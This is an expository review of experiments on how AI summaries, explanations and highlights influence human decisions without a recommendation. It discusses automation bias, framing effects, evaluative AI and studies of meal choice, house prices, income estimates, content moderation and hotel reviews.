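# Whether AI explanations and summaries change human decisions without a recommendation

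## Explanations without recommendations: terms and how their effect is measured

Many AI systems that support human decisions do not recommend one. They summarise a patient's record for a doctor, mark passages in a document for an investigator, or list a paper's strengths and weaknesses for an editor. The person who then decides is the decision-maker, as distinct from the patient or author whom the decision affects. Omitting a recommendation may help keep people in control of the decision, but that depends on how much reasons alone change what they decide, which experiments can measure.

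For example, a loan officer might review an application file containing payslips, bank statements, a credit history, and a letter explaining the applicant's five months without work. The bank can show the officer the file alone, the file with a half-page AI summary, the file with a single line from the AI system, "approve", or the file with both the line and the summary. The summary covers the steady salary and the gap in employment but does not say whether to lend.

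A *recommendation* is an output that names the decision to take or the answer to give. A score or label is also a recommendation if it amounts to an answer, as "low risk" does at a bank that lends to everyone with that label. An *explanation* is text or graphics that give reasons or evidence bearing on a decision, with or without a recommendation beside them. A *summary* is a shorter text made from source documents, which requires selecting, ordering and rewording what they contain. A *highlight* is a mark that draws attention to part of a text or image without stating a conclusion, such as yellow shading over an employment gap. An *explanation-only design* shows people the AI's reasons but not its answer.

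*Reliance* is how far a person's decision follows the AI's output, and *overreliance* is following that output when it is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag something, in place of one's own checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The first definition explicitly covers omissions, which matters here because summaries can mislead by what they leave out.

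Reliance is hard to apply as a concept when there is no recommendation to follow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that the person could make a prediction unaided and consults the AI's recommendation before deciding. In an explanation-only design, researchers can still compare decisions made with and without the explanation, and check both against the AI's withheld answer.

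### Four conditions, two differences

Let Y(e,r) be the average decision, here the share of applications that officers approve. The letter e is 1 if officers see the explanation (or summary, or highlights) and 0 if they do not; r does the same for the recommendation. The effect of the explanation without a recommendation is

Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

and its added effect when officers also see a recommendation is

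Y(1,1) − Y(0,1).

If the experimenter assigns officers to the four conditions at random, both differences are causal effects, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal. Officers can skip an explanation when they also have a recommendation, but they have to think about it when it is all they are given. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, suggest that this is why participants in their meal-choice experiments learned from explanations only when they came without a recommendation.

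Much of the research measures only the added effect. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes to solve with either the AI's predicted answer or that answer plus highlights drawn on the maze. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a prediction alone with the same prediction plus explanations from a language model, and found that the explanations brought no meaningful gain in average accuracy. Such results are common. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. But a small Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) does not mean that Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) is also small, since the recommendation may already have had any effect that the reasons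 could have had.

This example uses fictional numbers to show how to read the two differences. Suppose the AI favours approving 100 loan applications. It is right about the 80 applicants who would repay and wrong about the 20 who would default. In the conditions with no recommendation, the AI still has an answer, but officers do not see it.

| What officers see (fictional approval rates) | AI right (80 files) | AI wrong (20 files) | All 100 files |
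|---|---|---|---|
| File alone, Y(0,0) | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| File and summary, Y(1,0) | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| File and recommendation, Y(0,1) | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| File, summary and recommendation, Y(1,1) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Over all the files, the summary raises approvals by 8 points without a recommendation and by 4 points with one. The last column alone does not show that these effects are opposite. Without a recommendation, the summary improves decisions, because the whole increase comes from applicants who would repay. With one, it deepens overreliance, because the whole increase comes from applicants who would default, whose approval rate climbs from 60% to 80%.

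An average can also hide an effect. If a summary raised the approval rate by 5 percentage points on the 80 good files and cut it by 20 points on the 20 bad ones, decisions would improve on both groups, but the overall approval rate would not change, because 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.

In the pilot study for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time when they saw no explanation, 62.5% when the explanation listed the features behind the recommendation, and 70.9% when it consisted of predicted outcomes. Predicted outcomes may have made people worse at catching errors, while feature lists may have had little effect.

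A finer split also uses the person's own first answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) separates people who start out wrong and follow a correct AI from people who start out right and follow an incorrect one. This requires people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's output. According to earlier work that Gajos and Mamykina cite, committing first can itself reduce the overreliance being measured.

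### New information or new presentation

A summary can change a loan officer's decision by adding a fact the officer did not have, or by the way it presents facts already in the file. If the AI finds a court judgment against the applicant in a public register and the officer then declines the loan, the officer is responding to new evidence. An officer who declines because the summary puts an employment gap from the file in its first sentence is responding to the presentation.

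Guo and colleagues give this distinction a mathematical form. A model takes the features of a case, X, and produces a prediction, Ŷ. A second procedure computes the explanation, Z, from X and Ŷ. Now imagine an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how all these signals relate to the true state of the world and always picks the best action given what it has seen. Write R for the performance that this reasoner can expect. Their first proposition is that

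R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An explanation adds no information for a reasoner who already has everything that went into it. The same is true of the prediction if the reasoner sees all of the model's inputs. So when such an explanation improves a person's decisions, it does so because the person was not extracting all the information in the case. Guo and colleagues call the causal effect of giving people the explanation its "behavioral value", and they measure it by the quality of decisions.

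The ideal reasoner, though, already knows how strongly a five-month employment gap predicts default, and a real officer may not. A note in the summary that short gaps rarely matter would therefore give the officer useful information that the ideal reasoner already has. This means the proposition does not separate honest instruction from slanted presentation. A direct experiment comes closer by showing different officers two summaries that state the same facts and differ only in order, emphasis or wording. Any difference in approval rates is then an effect of presentation.

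The closest realistic example of this comes from web search. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary of those results, which covered only the benefits or only the harms and added no facts. Participants who saw no summary were the control group, so the comparison is close to Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) with the facts held constant.

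Benefit summaries raised attitudes by 0.38 points on a six-point scale, and harm summaries lowered them by 0.40, each roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Harm summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while benefit summaries on their own had no clear effect on either. These are small to moderate effects on opinions, measured minutes after people looked at a page whose links they could not click. A considered decision about a loan might well be harder to change. Still, a one-sided selection of the facts shifted people's views even though the full set was on the screen in every condition.

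### The implied recommendation

An *implied recommendation* is an answer that a text does not state but that a reader can infer from the reasons it gives. If half a page on an applicant covers three missed payments and nothing good, the loan officer knows that the system's assessment is unfavorable. People also infer unstated information from ordinary explanations. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg argue that someone who hears "E because C" systematically learns more than that C and E happened and that C caused E.

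Researchers can test whether reasons reveal the system's answer by removing the recommendation, showing the reasons to a new group of readers, and asking them what the system's answer was. The reasons reveal the answer if these readers are more accurate than readers who see the file without the reasons. This baseline is fairer than chance because readers can often guess the answer without the reasons. If the system approves 80% of applications, a reader who always guesses "approve" will be right 80% of the time, and an experienced officer can often predict a credit model's decision from the file. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used a similar baseline. Participants predicted the AI's suggestions on new images from explanations, and a group with no explanations did the same task.

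The test comes from research on whether explanations help an observer predict a model's output. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much more often an observer predicts the output correctly from the input and explanation than from the input alone. They also checked whether the observer could predict the output from the explanation alone, which they call leakage. Human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in a set of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time in a set of problems on how two sentences relate. The observer was a language model trained for the task, so these figures show that the answer could be found in the explanations, but not that a busy human reader would find it.

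Hase and colleagues reasonably do not regard leakage as a fault, since good reasons for an answer tend to point to that answer. This complicates explanation-only designs, because the reasons most useful to a decision-maker probably also reveal what the system would have recommended.

Human readers do worse than the language model, at least on unfamiliar material. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people charts of a signal over time, highlighting the part that had supposedly determined a simulated AI's classification. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer on 20 more charts. Even when the highlights were fully accurate, only some participants did well above chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so a reader can predict the AI's answer without understanding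 the reason for it. The task was deliberately abstract, and an officer reading plain English about missed payments has a much easier time.

Readers may also infer an answer that the system never gave. When participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) wanted information that an explanation of a prediction about an applicant did not cover, they rarely concluded that it was missing. They assumed something about how the explanation worked and derived the information from that. An officer who mistakes a neutral summary for a "no" is also acting on an implied recommendation. A good version of the test therefore records which answer people infer, as well as whether it matches the hidden one.

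### How reasons change decisions

Readers can fail this test completely and still decide differently, because reasons can affect a decision without revealing an answer. The most obvious way is through the selection of evidence. Xu and colleagues' summaries worked this way, but participants could see the rest of the evidence on the same page. When a summary replaces a file that nobody has time to read, readers don't see what it omits. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical explanation that shifts blame away from the AI by leaving out a vehicle's delayed braking system, though every sentence in it could be true.

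Where a summary appears matters even when its content is identical. Xu and colleagues put the same summaries either at the top of the page or in the middle, so this part of their study varies only their position. The top position moved attitudes slightly more but made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of order with product reviews. It estimates that an AI summary moved attitudes to a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it before the customer reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews were about equally influential in either position, so reduced attention to whatever comes second doesn't fully explain the drop. The positive and negative summaries state different facts (the camera's autofocus is "fast" in one and "slow" in the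 other), so the study is evidence about order but not about wording.

In the classic study of wording, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise would save nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. A second group faced the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. In this group, 78% took the gamble. This is a *framing effect*, in which wording or emphasis changes people's decisions while the facts stay the same. AI summaries can introduce a framing effect whenever they reword their sources. One way to look for this risk is to count the summaries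 whose sentiment differs from that of their source.

Two recent studies hint at when framing affects people's judgments. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students' decisions differed by 19 points between gain and loss wording when they had opened at most one card of further information, and did not clearly differ when they had opened more. The students chose how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have been harder to sway anyway, so this does not establish that reading further protects people. In the human trial for *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), people's acceptance of false claims varied with the framing, though this result was only just statistically significant, and their acceptance of true claims did not reliably vary. If the result for false claims holds up, the harm from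 framing occurs where the text is wrong, which is another reason to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong.

Explanations also draw attention away from the evidence. An eye-tracking study in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that when AI advice on a shift plan came with an explanation, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They did not accept significantly more of the advice, but the shift in attention could still matter when the plan contains a problem that the explanation misses.

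Research on automation bias began with that kind of failure. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on a research programme with Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which they follow a machine's directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one experiment, 80 students had to respond to 100 events during simulated flight tasks. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, of which students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave a wrong directive on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, even though they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

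The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, so blind faith in the aid does not explain these errors. Students averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.68 without it, but those with the aid did much worse where it failed. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not cure it. Skitka's aid gave directives, so applying the result to summaries is an extrapolation. But an officer who treats a summary as complete is in much the same position as a student who waits for the aid to announce the next event.

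Finally, reasons can make an outcome easier to imagine, and people judge an outcome to be more likely after they have imagined or explained it. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, trace this finding to a 1977 experiment by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a particular event, such as suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, might have occurred later in the patient's life. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, they rated it as more likely than people who had not explained it did.

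Psychologists disagree somewhat about the mechanism. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, attributes the effect to availability, meaning that what comes to mind easily seems probable. Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), attributes it to what the task makes people do. To explain a possibility, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence, neglecting the alternatives as they do so. On Koehler's account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. Reading a fluent AI paragraph on why an applicant might default could be such a task.

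But the participants in 1977 wrote the explanations themselves, and writing an explanation takes more involvement than reading one from an AI. However, the psychologists Tešić and Hahn point to research in which giving people an explanation also raised their confidence in the thing explained. It is still unclear how large the effect is for a loan officer who skims half a page.

In Hirt and Markman's experiments, people who explained two possible outcomes made less biased judgments than people who explained one. The second outcome did not have to be the opposite of the first, but people had to find it plausible. To apply this remedy to the loan officer's case, the summary would include a credible account of how the applicant repays as well as the account of how the applicant defaults.

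## Reasons shown without the answer: choosing meals and estimating house prices

In Gajos and Mamykina's three online experiments, people looked at pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. A simulated AI system called the Meal Assistant helped with some of the questions. In two experiments it recommended a meal and gave a reason. In the third it gave only a reason, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", and people had to work out which meal the reason supported.

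### The meal experiments

Each question depended on one fact about nutrition, for instance that soybeans contain more protein than most other beans. Everyone answered 24 questions, three on each of eight facts. The first question on a fact was a pre-test of what the person already knew. The second was the intervention, when the person received the help being tested. The third was a post-test of whether the person had learned the fact. Questions on different facts were mixed in random order.

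Every participant went through three conditions, with different facts in each. Two were baselines without AI. In the minimal feedback baseline, people answered unaided and then saw only "Correct" or "Not quite". In the explanation feedback baseline, they also saw the relevant fact after answering, which could help them on the post-test but not on the intervention question. In the third condition, people had the Meal Assistant's help before they settled on an answer, and they were not told whether it was right.

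Gajos and Mamykina scored people by *normalized change*, a measure from education research:

c = (after − before) / (1 − before) if the score rises

c = (after − before) / before if the score falls

and c = 0 if it stays the same. Someone who gets half of the pre-test questions right and three-quarters of the intervention questions right has closed half of the gap to a perfect score, so c = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The immediate benefit of a condition compares the intervention with the pre-test, and learning compares the post-test with the pre-test.

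This measure isn't quite symmetric. A person who improves from two right answers out of three to all three scores +1, but a person who drops from two to one scores −0.5. If people get more than half of the questions right overall, luck alone will produce a positive average. That may be why the minimal feedback baseline averaged between 0.11 and 0.19 in every experiment, although it gave people almost no help. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

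| AI help tested | Measure | AI help | Explanation feedback | Minimal feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: recommendation and reason (251 people) | Immediate benefit | 0.341 | 0.158 | 0.167 |
| | Learning | 0.206 | 0.325 | 0.189 |
| Experiment 2: own answer first, then recommendation and reason (268 people) | Immediate benefit | 0.391 | 0.178 | 0.110 |
| | Learning | 0.121 | 0.354 | 0.157 |
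| Experiment 3: reason only (221 people) | Immediate benefit | 0.422 | 0.144 | 0.158 |
| | Learning | 0.342 | 0.320 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's choices at the time, but people learned more than they did with minimal feedback only when they saw the reason without a recommendation (0.342 against 0.138). When they saw both, they learned about as much as with minimal feedback (0.206 against 0.189). People learned a lot from identical reasons in the explanation feedback baseline, so they seem not to have taken the reasons in when the recommendation was already on the screen.

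Asking people to answer first did not fix this. Gajos and Mamykina had expected it to, because answering first reduces overreliance. They suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the recommended meal without combining the reason with what they already knew. The idea of removing the recommendation came partly from research on navigation. In that research, people who saw their position on a map found their way as well as people who also saw arrows showing where to turn, and they learned more about the area.

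The evidence for the effect of removing the recommendation is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the reasons. Within each experiment, the comparison with the baselines is randomized, but comparing reasons alone with reasons plus a recommendation means comparing separate experiments with different participants. Most people in Experiment 1 were unpaid volunteers (217 of 251), while most in Experiment 3 were paid online workers (185 of 221). The higher immediate benefit in Experiment 3 (0.422 against 0.341) therefore does not establish that people choose better without a recommendation.

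A replication of Experiment 3 recruited only volunteers and reproduced all the significant differences, so the type of recruit probably does not explain the learning. The paper gives the replication's size as 270 people in the results and 300 in the introduction. The counts by gender and by recruitment source both add up to 300.

People also differed in how much they learned from reasons alone. Gajos and Mamykina measured *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and used it to divide participants from Experiment 3 and its replication into two groups. With reasons alone, the high-need group learned more (0.388) than the low-need group (0.255). The groups did not differ significantly in either baseline. An explanation-only design may therefore help people most if they were already inclined to think the problem through.

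The Meal Assistant was always right, although the instructions warned people that it might be wrong. The experiments could therefore test whether people learn from good reasons, but they cannot show what people do with bad ones. The choices had little consequence, and the participants were not nutritionists. Green arrows on the screen pointed to the reason in Experiment 3 and to the recommended answer in the other two. Gajos and Mamykina think this difference mattered little, because people learned from explanation feedback without any arrows.

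A bigger limitation is that the reasons nearly gave the answer away. They were *contrastive*, meaning that they included only what was relevant to choosing one meal over the other. If the question is about fat and only one plate has avocado on it, anyone who can see the plates can infer the answer from "Avocados are a significant source of fat", so that sentence is an implied recommendation. The experiment therefore shows the value of letting people make one short inference themselves, and is weaker evidence about reasons that leave the decision open.

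### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that hiding the answer does not go far enough. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to decide, whether confident or not, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. Miller thinks most AI decision support behaves like Bluster and should behave like Prudence, an approach he calls *evaluative AI*.

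On this view, an explanation-only design is still Bluster because it explains only the option the system favours. Miller describes such designs as Bluster pausing before giving an opinion. In the third meal experiment, the system never gave its opinion, but Miller's objection still applies because people received no help with any other option, even if they doubted the hidden answer.

Miller bases his argument on research into how experts decide, which finds that they tend to use intuition to narrow the field to a few likely options and then look for evidence on each. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. An ordinary AI explanation is no use for testing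 a conclusion, because it typically gives no evidence against the recommended answer.

His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that picks out three of seven possible categories as likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then do the same for melanoma. The tool doesn't recommend a diagnosis, but its shortlist is already a judgement about which ones are likely. If the true diagnosis is among the other four, the doctor may never ask about it.

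Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that considering several options is unlikely to take less effort than considering one. He recommends his approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore. He also reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, which is weak evidence. In earlier research he cites, people least liked the designs that most reduced their overreliance.

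### Weight of evidence

To show evidence for and against each option, a system needs some way of measuring it. One of the tools that Miller suggests is *weight of evidence*, which compares how common a fact is when an option is true with how common it is when the option is false. For an option h and a fact e,

W(h : e) = ln [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ].

The weight is positive if the fact supports the option and negative if it counts against it. Adding the weight to the log odds before learning the fact gives the log odds afterwards.

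In a fictional town, a third of houses sell in the "high" price band, so the odds that a house is in that band start at 1 to 2, or 0.5. Of the high-priced houses, 60% have renovated kitchens, compared with 15% of the others, which gives a ratio of 4 and a weight of ln 4 = +1.39. Only 10% of high-priced houses stand on a main road, compared with 30% of the others, which gives a ratio of one-third and a weight of −1.10. A house with a renovated kitchen on a main road therefore has a total weight of +0.29 for "high". If the two facts are independent within each group, the odds become 0.5 × 4 × ⅓ = 0.67, a probability of 40%. The evidence slightly favours "high", but the house is still more likely to be in another band.

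A system can draw these weights as a bar chart for each option, with supporting facts pointing one way and opposing facts the other. A reader can then work out the model's answer by adding up the bars for "low", "medium" and "high" and allowing for how common each band is. The reader can also see whether the runner-up is close, which a recommendation alone does not show.

### Estimating house prices

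Le and colleagues (2024), including Miller, ran the first experiment to test this design on people. They asked 302 members of the public to judge how likely each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, was to be in the low, medium or high price band. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw the evidence for the model's prediction but not the prediction, so they did not know which band the evidence was about. The third group could see evidence for and against all three bands, with no recommendation.

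The model was wrong about half of the houses, by design. The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is based on the squared difference between the probability a person gives and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most.

| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for every band |
|---|---|---|---|
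| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreement with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreement with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Completion time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw evidence for every band made significantly better estimates than either of the other groups, and took no longer to make them. They agreed with the model's mistakes much less often than people who saw a recommendation. They also agreed with it slightly less often when it was right, 76% of the time compared with 82%. The benefit clearly outweighs this loss when the model is wrong half of the time, but the balance would be less favorable with a model that was wrong one time in twenty.

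The experiment had no group without AI, so it compares three ways of presenting AI evidence but cannot show whether any of them is better than looking at the house alone. The lack of such a group also makes the 53% and 54% hard to interpret. When a model is wrong about a house, perhaps because the house sold for far less than its features suggest, people will often be wrong about it too. Some of the agreement with hidden mistakes must therefore come from people making the same mistake independently.

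In a second experiment, another 95 people explained their choices in writing. People who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored it and went by the features of the house. That makes sense, because a bar showing that the kitchen supports a prediction is not much help if you don't know what the prediction is. In the meal experiments, the link from reason to answer was far more obvious, which may be why reasons alone worked there.

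People who saw evidence for every band used it more, and some of them noticed when the evidence for two bands was about equally strong. They then relied on the features of the house or chose the band that seemed slightly better. But for one house, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high". All participants chose "medium", although the correct answer was "high".

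### A null result with incomes

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) tested the same idea with a control group and found no improvement. He gave 375 participants in Germany 20 facts about each of four real people, including their age, education, working hours and health. Participants estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income and could receive a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The AI was a simple statistical model that correctly classified 15 of the 20 people in the pool.

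His five groups include all four conditions needed to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of a recommendation:

| | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, Y(0,0) | 0.200 | 41 |
| Evidence only, Y(1,0) | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation only, Y(0,1) | 0.173 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence, Y(1,1) | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence available on request | 0.230 | 52 |

In these averages, showing the evidence improved the score by 0.015 without a recommendation and worsened it by 0.028 with one. The five groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so this pattern could easily be chance, though it would fit the idea that reasons help more without a recommendation. The group closest to Miller's proposal, whose members clicked buttons to open the evidence for and against, had the worst average score. All three groups with access to the evidence took significantly longer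 than the control group but did not report a higher mental workload.

This may be partly because people didn't look hard enough. Of the 91 people who could open the evidence, 57 opened both sides in every round. The AI still seems to have changed how people thought. When Kornowicz asked participants to describe their decisions, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 51% to 66% in the groups with AI. He interprets this as a sign that people were relying on the system for some of their thinking, even in groups that saw no recommendation.

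I would not take this as a refutation of the house price result, however.

The study could reliably detect only medium-sized differences, and each person's score was based on four estimates. The task also had only two possible answers, so every fact that supported one counted equally against the other. In symbols, W(not h : e) = −W(h : e), and a second chart would mirror the first. Showing evidence for every option gives more information when there are three price bands or seven diagnoses, and Kornowicz suggests testing decisions with more options.

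### Same accuracy, different errors

Average accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the UK whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. The AI, which used prepared answers from GPT-4, was right 70% of the time. Some people worked without AI, some received a recommendation with or without further material, and some could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation.

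Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller then used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two cases apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes. If H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes that the person accepts, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, the two quantities are

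d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Suppose half of the themes are real. A cautious person accepts 50% of real themes and 10% of false ones, while a lenient person accepts 90% and 50%. Both are right 70% of the time, and both have a d′ of 1.28. But c is +0.64 for the cautious person and −0.64 for the lenient one. In a criminal investigation, the lenient person would accuse many more innocent people.

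Recommendations made people more lenient. Compared with no AI, a recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not a significant change. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but knowledge did not affect c.

These results are decent support for the claim that recommendations shift people's standards, and weaker support for the claim that evidence alone does not. The shift of 0.09 with evidence alone was in the same direction as the others, and a larger study might confirm it. A lower threshold is also not always worse. People without AI were already very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so some leniency could have helped them miss fewer real ones. Exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with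 28.9 for a recommendation alone.

### When the model is wrong

If a system shows only the evidence for a hidden answer and that answer is wrong, the reader gets no help in finding the right one and may not realise that the evidence is one-sided. If the system shows evidence for every option, the reader at least sees some evidence for the right answer, though it comes from the same model that got the answer wrong.

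In the house price experiment, people agreed with the model's mistakes about equally often whether they saw evidence for a hidden prediction (54%) or for every band (53%). When the model was right, people who saw evidence for every band agreed with it 76% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw evidence for a hidden prediction. People with evidence for every band agreed with correct predictions 22 points more often than with wrong ones. The gap was 8 points for people who saw a recommendation and only 5 for people who saw evidence for a hidden prediction, who could barely use it to tell good predictions from bad. Removing the recommendation seems to have reduced overreliance, and adding evidence for the other bands let people recover much of the useful advice.

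Showing evidence for several options also compared well with giving recommendations in a larger test. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts on a mock social media site and choose the legal provision each post broke. One group had no AI help, another saw a suggested provision with a short rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. Each person with AI help handled one post where the AI was right and one where it was wrong.

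When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people who saw arguments on several provisions chose the correct one, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single suggestion. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. People took longer with the arguments. When the AI was right, their median time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 seconds for those who saw a single suggestion.

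Compared with arguments on several provisions, the suggestion gains 4.7 points when the AI is right and loses 28 when it is wrong. The two designs therefore roughly break even when the AI is right about six times as often as it is wrong, or 86% of the time. Below that, the arguments produce more correct reports. This estimate assumes that people would behave the same way with a more reliable AI, but they might well check it less.

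The result is more impressive because Sekwenz and colleagues gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments than its competitors, so the display of several provisions favoured the same mistake as the single suggestion. Most people shown several provisions still resisted it. The advantage was largest when the wrong provision was close in meaning to the right one, and much smaller when it was plainly irrelevant, since people tended to spot those errors with either design.

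Participants also had to write down their reasons for reporting each post. Although the arguments had improved their choices, independent coders found no reliable difference in the quality of the written reasons between the three groups. Sekwenz and colleagues conclude that the arguments help people revise a choice but not justify it. This is in slight tension with the meal experiments, where people shown only reasons did seem to absorb them.

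The house that everyone misjudged shows that evidence for every option still depends on the model that supplies it. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose having several models, built from different sources and styles of reasoning, debate the options and the evidence. This could expose an error that would affect the evidence for every option if one model supplied it all, as long as the models do not all make the same mistake. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea on people.

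In Sekwenz and colleagues' display, the provisions that were not part of the planned error often had only minimal or placeholder arguments. A legal duty to show both sides would have to rule this out. Otherwise, a system could favor one answer and still comply by giving a full case for it and token arguments for the rest.

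## Highlighted words and marked images

Highlights reveal less about which answer the evidence supports than any of the displays described so far. A bar chart for the "medium" price band at least shows which answer it supports, while a shaded sentence only directs readers' attention, and they have to work out why it matters. If any AI help can leave people's decisions unchanged, marks of this kind seem the most likely to.

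### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) ran an early test with 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the other half about stays they had imagined. People are very bad at telling the two apart. A simple statistical model that adds up a weight for each word classified 87% of the reviews correctly.

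Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each after three practice examples. Some participants saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted in shades of blue. The shading showed the size of a word's weight but not which prediction it supported, because Lai and Tan didn't want to reveal the model's prediction. Other participants saw the prediction itself, alone or with other information.

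| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Review alone | 51.1% |
| Shaded words | 57.6% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Tan's lecture slides, *Towards Human-Centered Explanations of AI Predictions*, give the figure for shaded words alone. That figure implies that shading added 6.5 points without a prediction and 10.6 points with one. In the meal experiments, reasons seemed to have more effect without a recommendation. The results probably differ because readers can understand "avocados are a significant source of fat" by itself, but not a "my" shaded blue. The blue words do look like reasons to believe a prediction when they appear next to one.

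Participants followed the AI's prediction 78.7% of the time when it came with highlighted words, and 73.4% of the time when the highlighted words were picked at random. Even random highlighting produced significantly more agreement than the prediction alone.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gain in accuracy came from agreement. If people had followed 78.7% of the predictions without regard to whether they were right, their accuracy would have been

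0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71%,

which is close to the 72.5% they achieved. So the shading seems to have helped mainly by making people follow a good model more often. With a model that was right half of the time, the same extra agreement would have gained nothing.

Part of the smaller gain from shading alone may also have come from the practice examples. One was a fake review with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant described looking for the same pattern afterwards. Lai and Tan suspect that there might have been no improvement without the examples.

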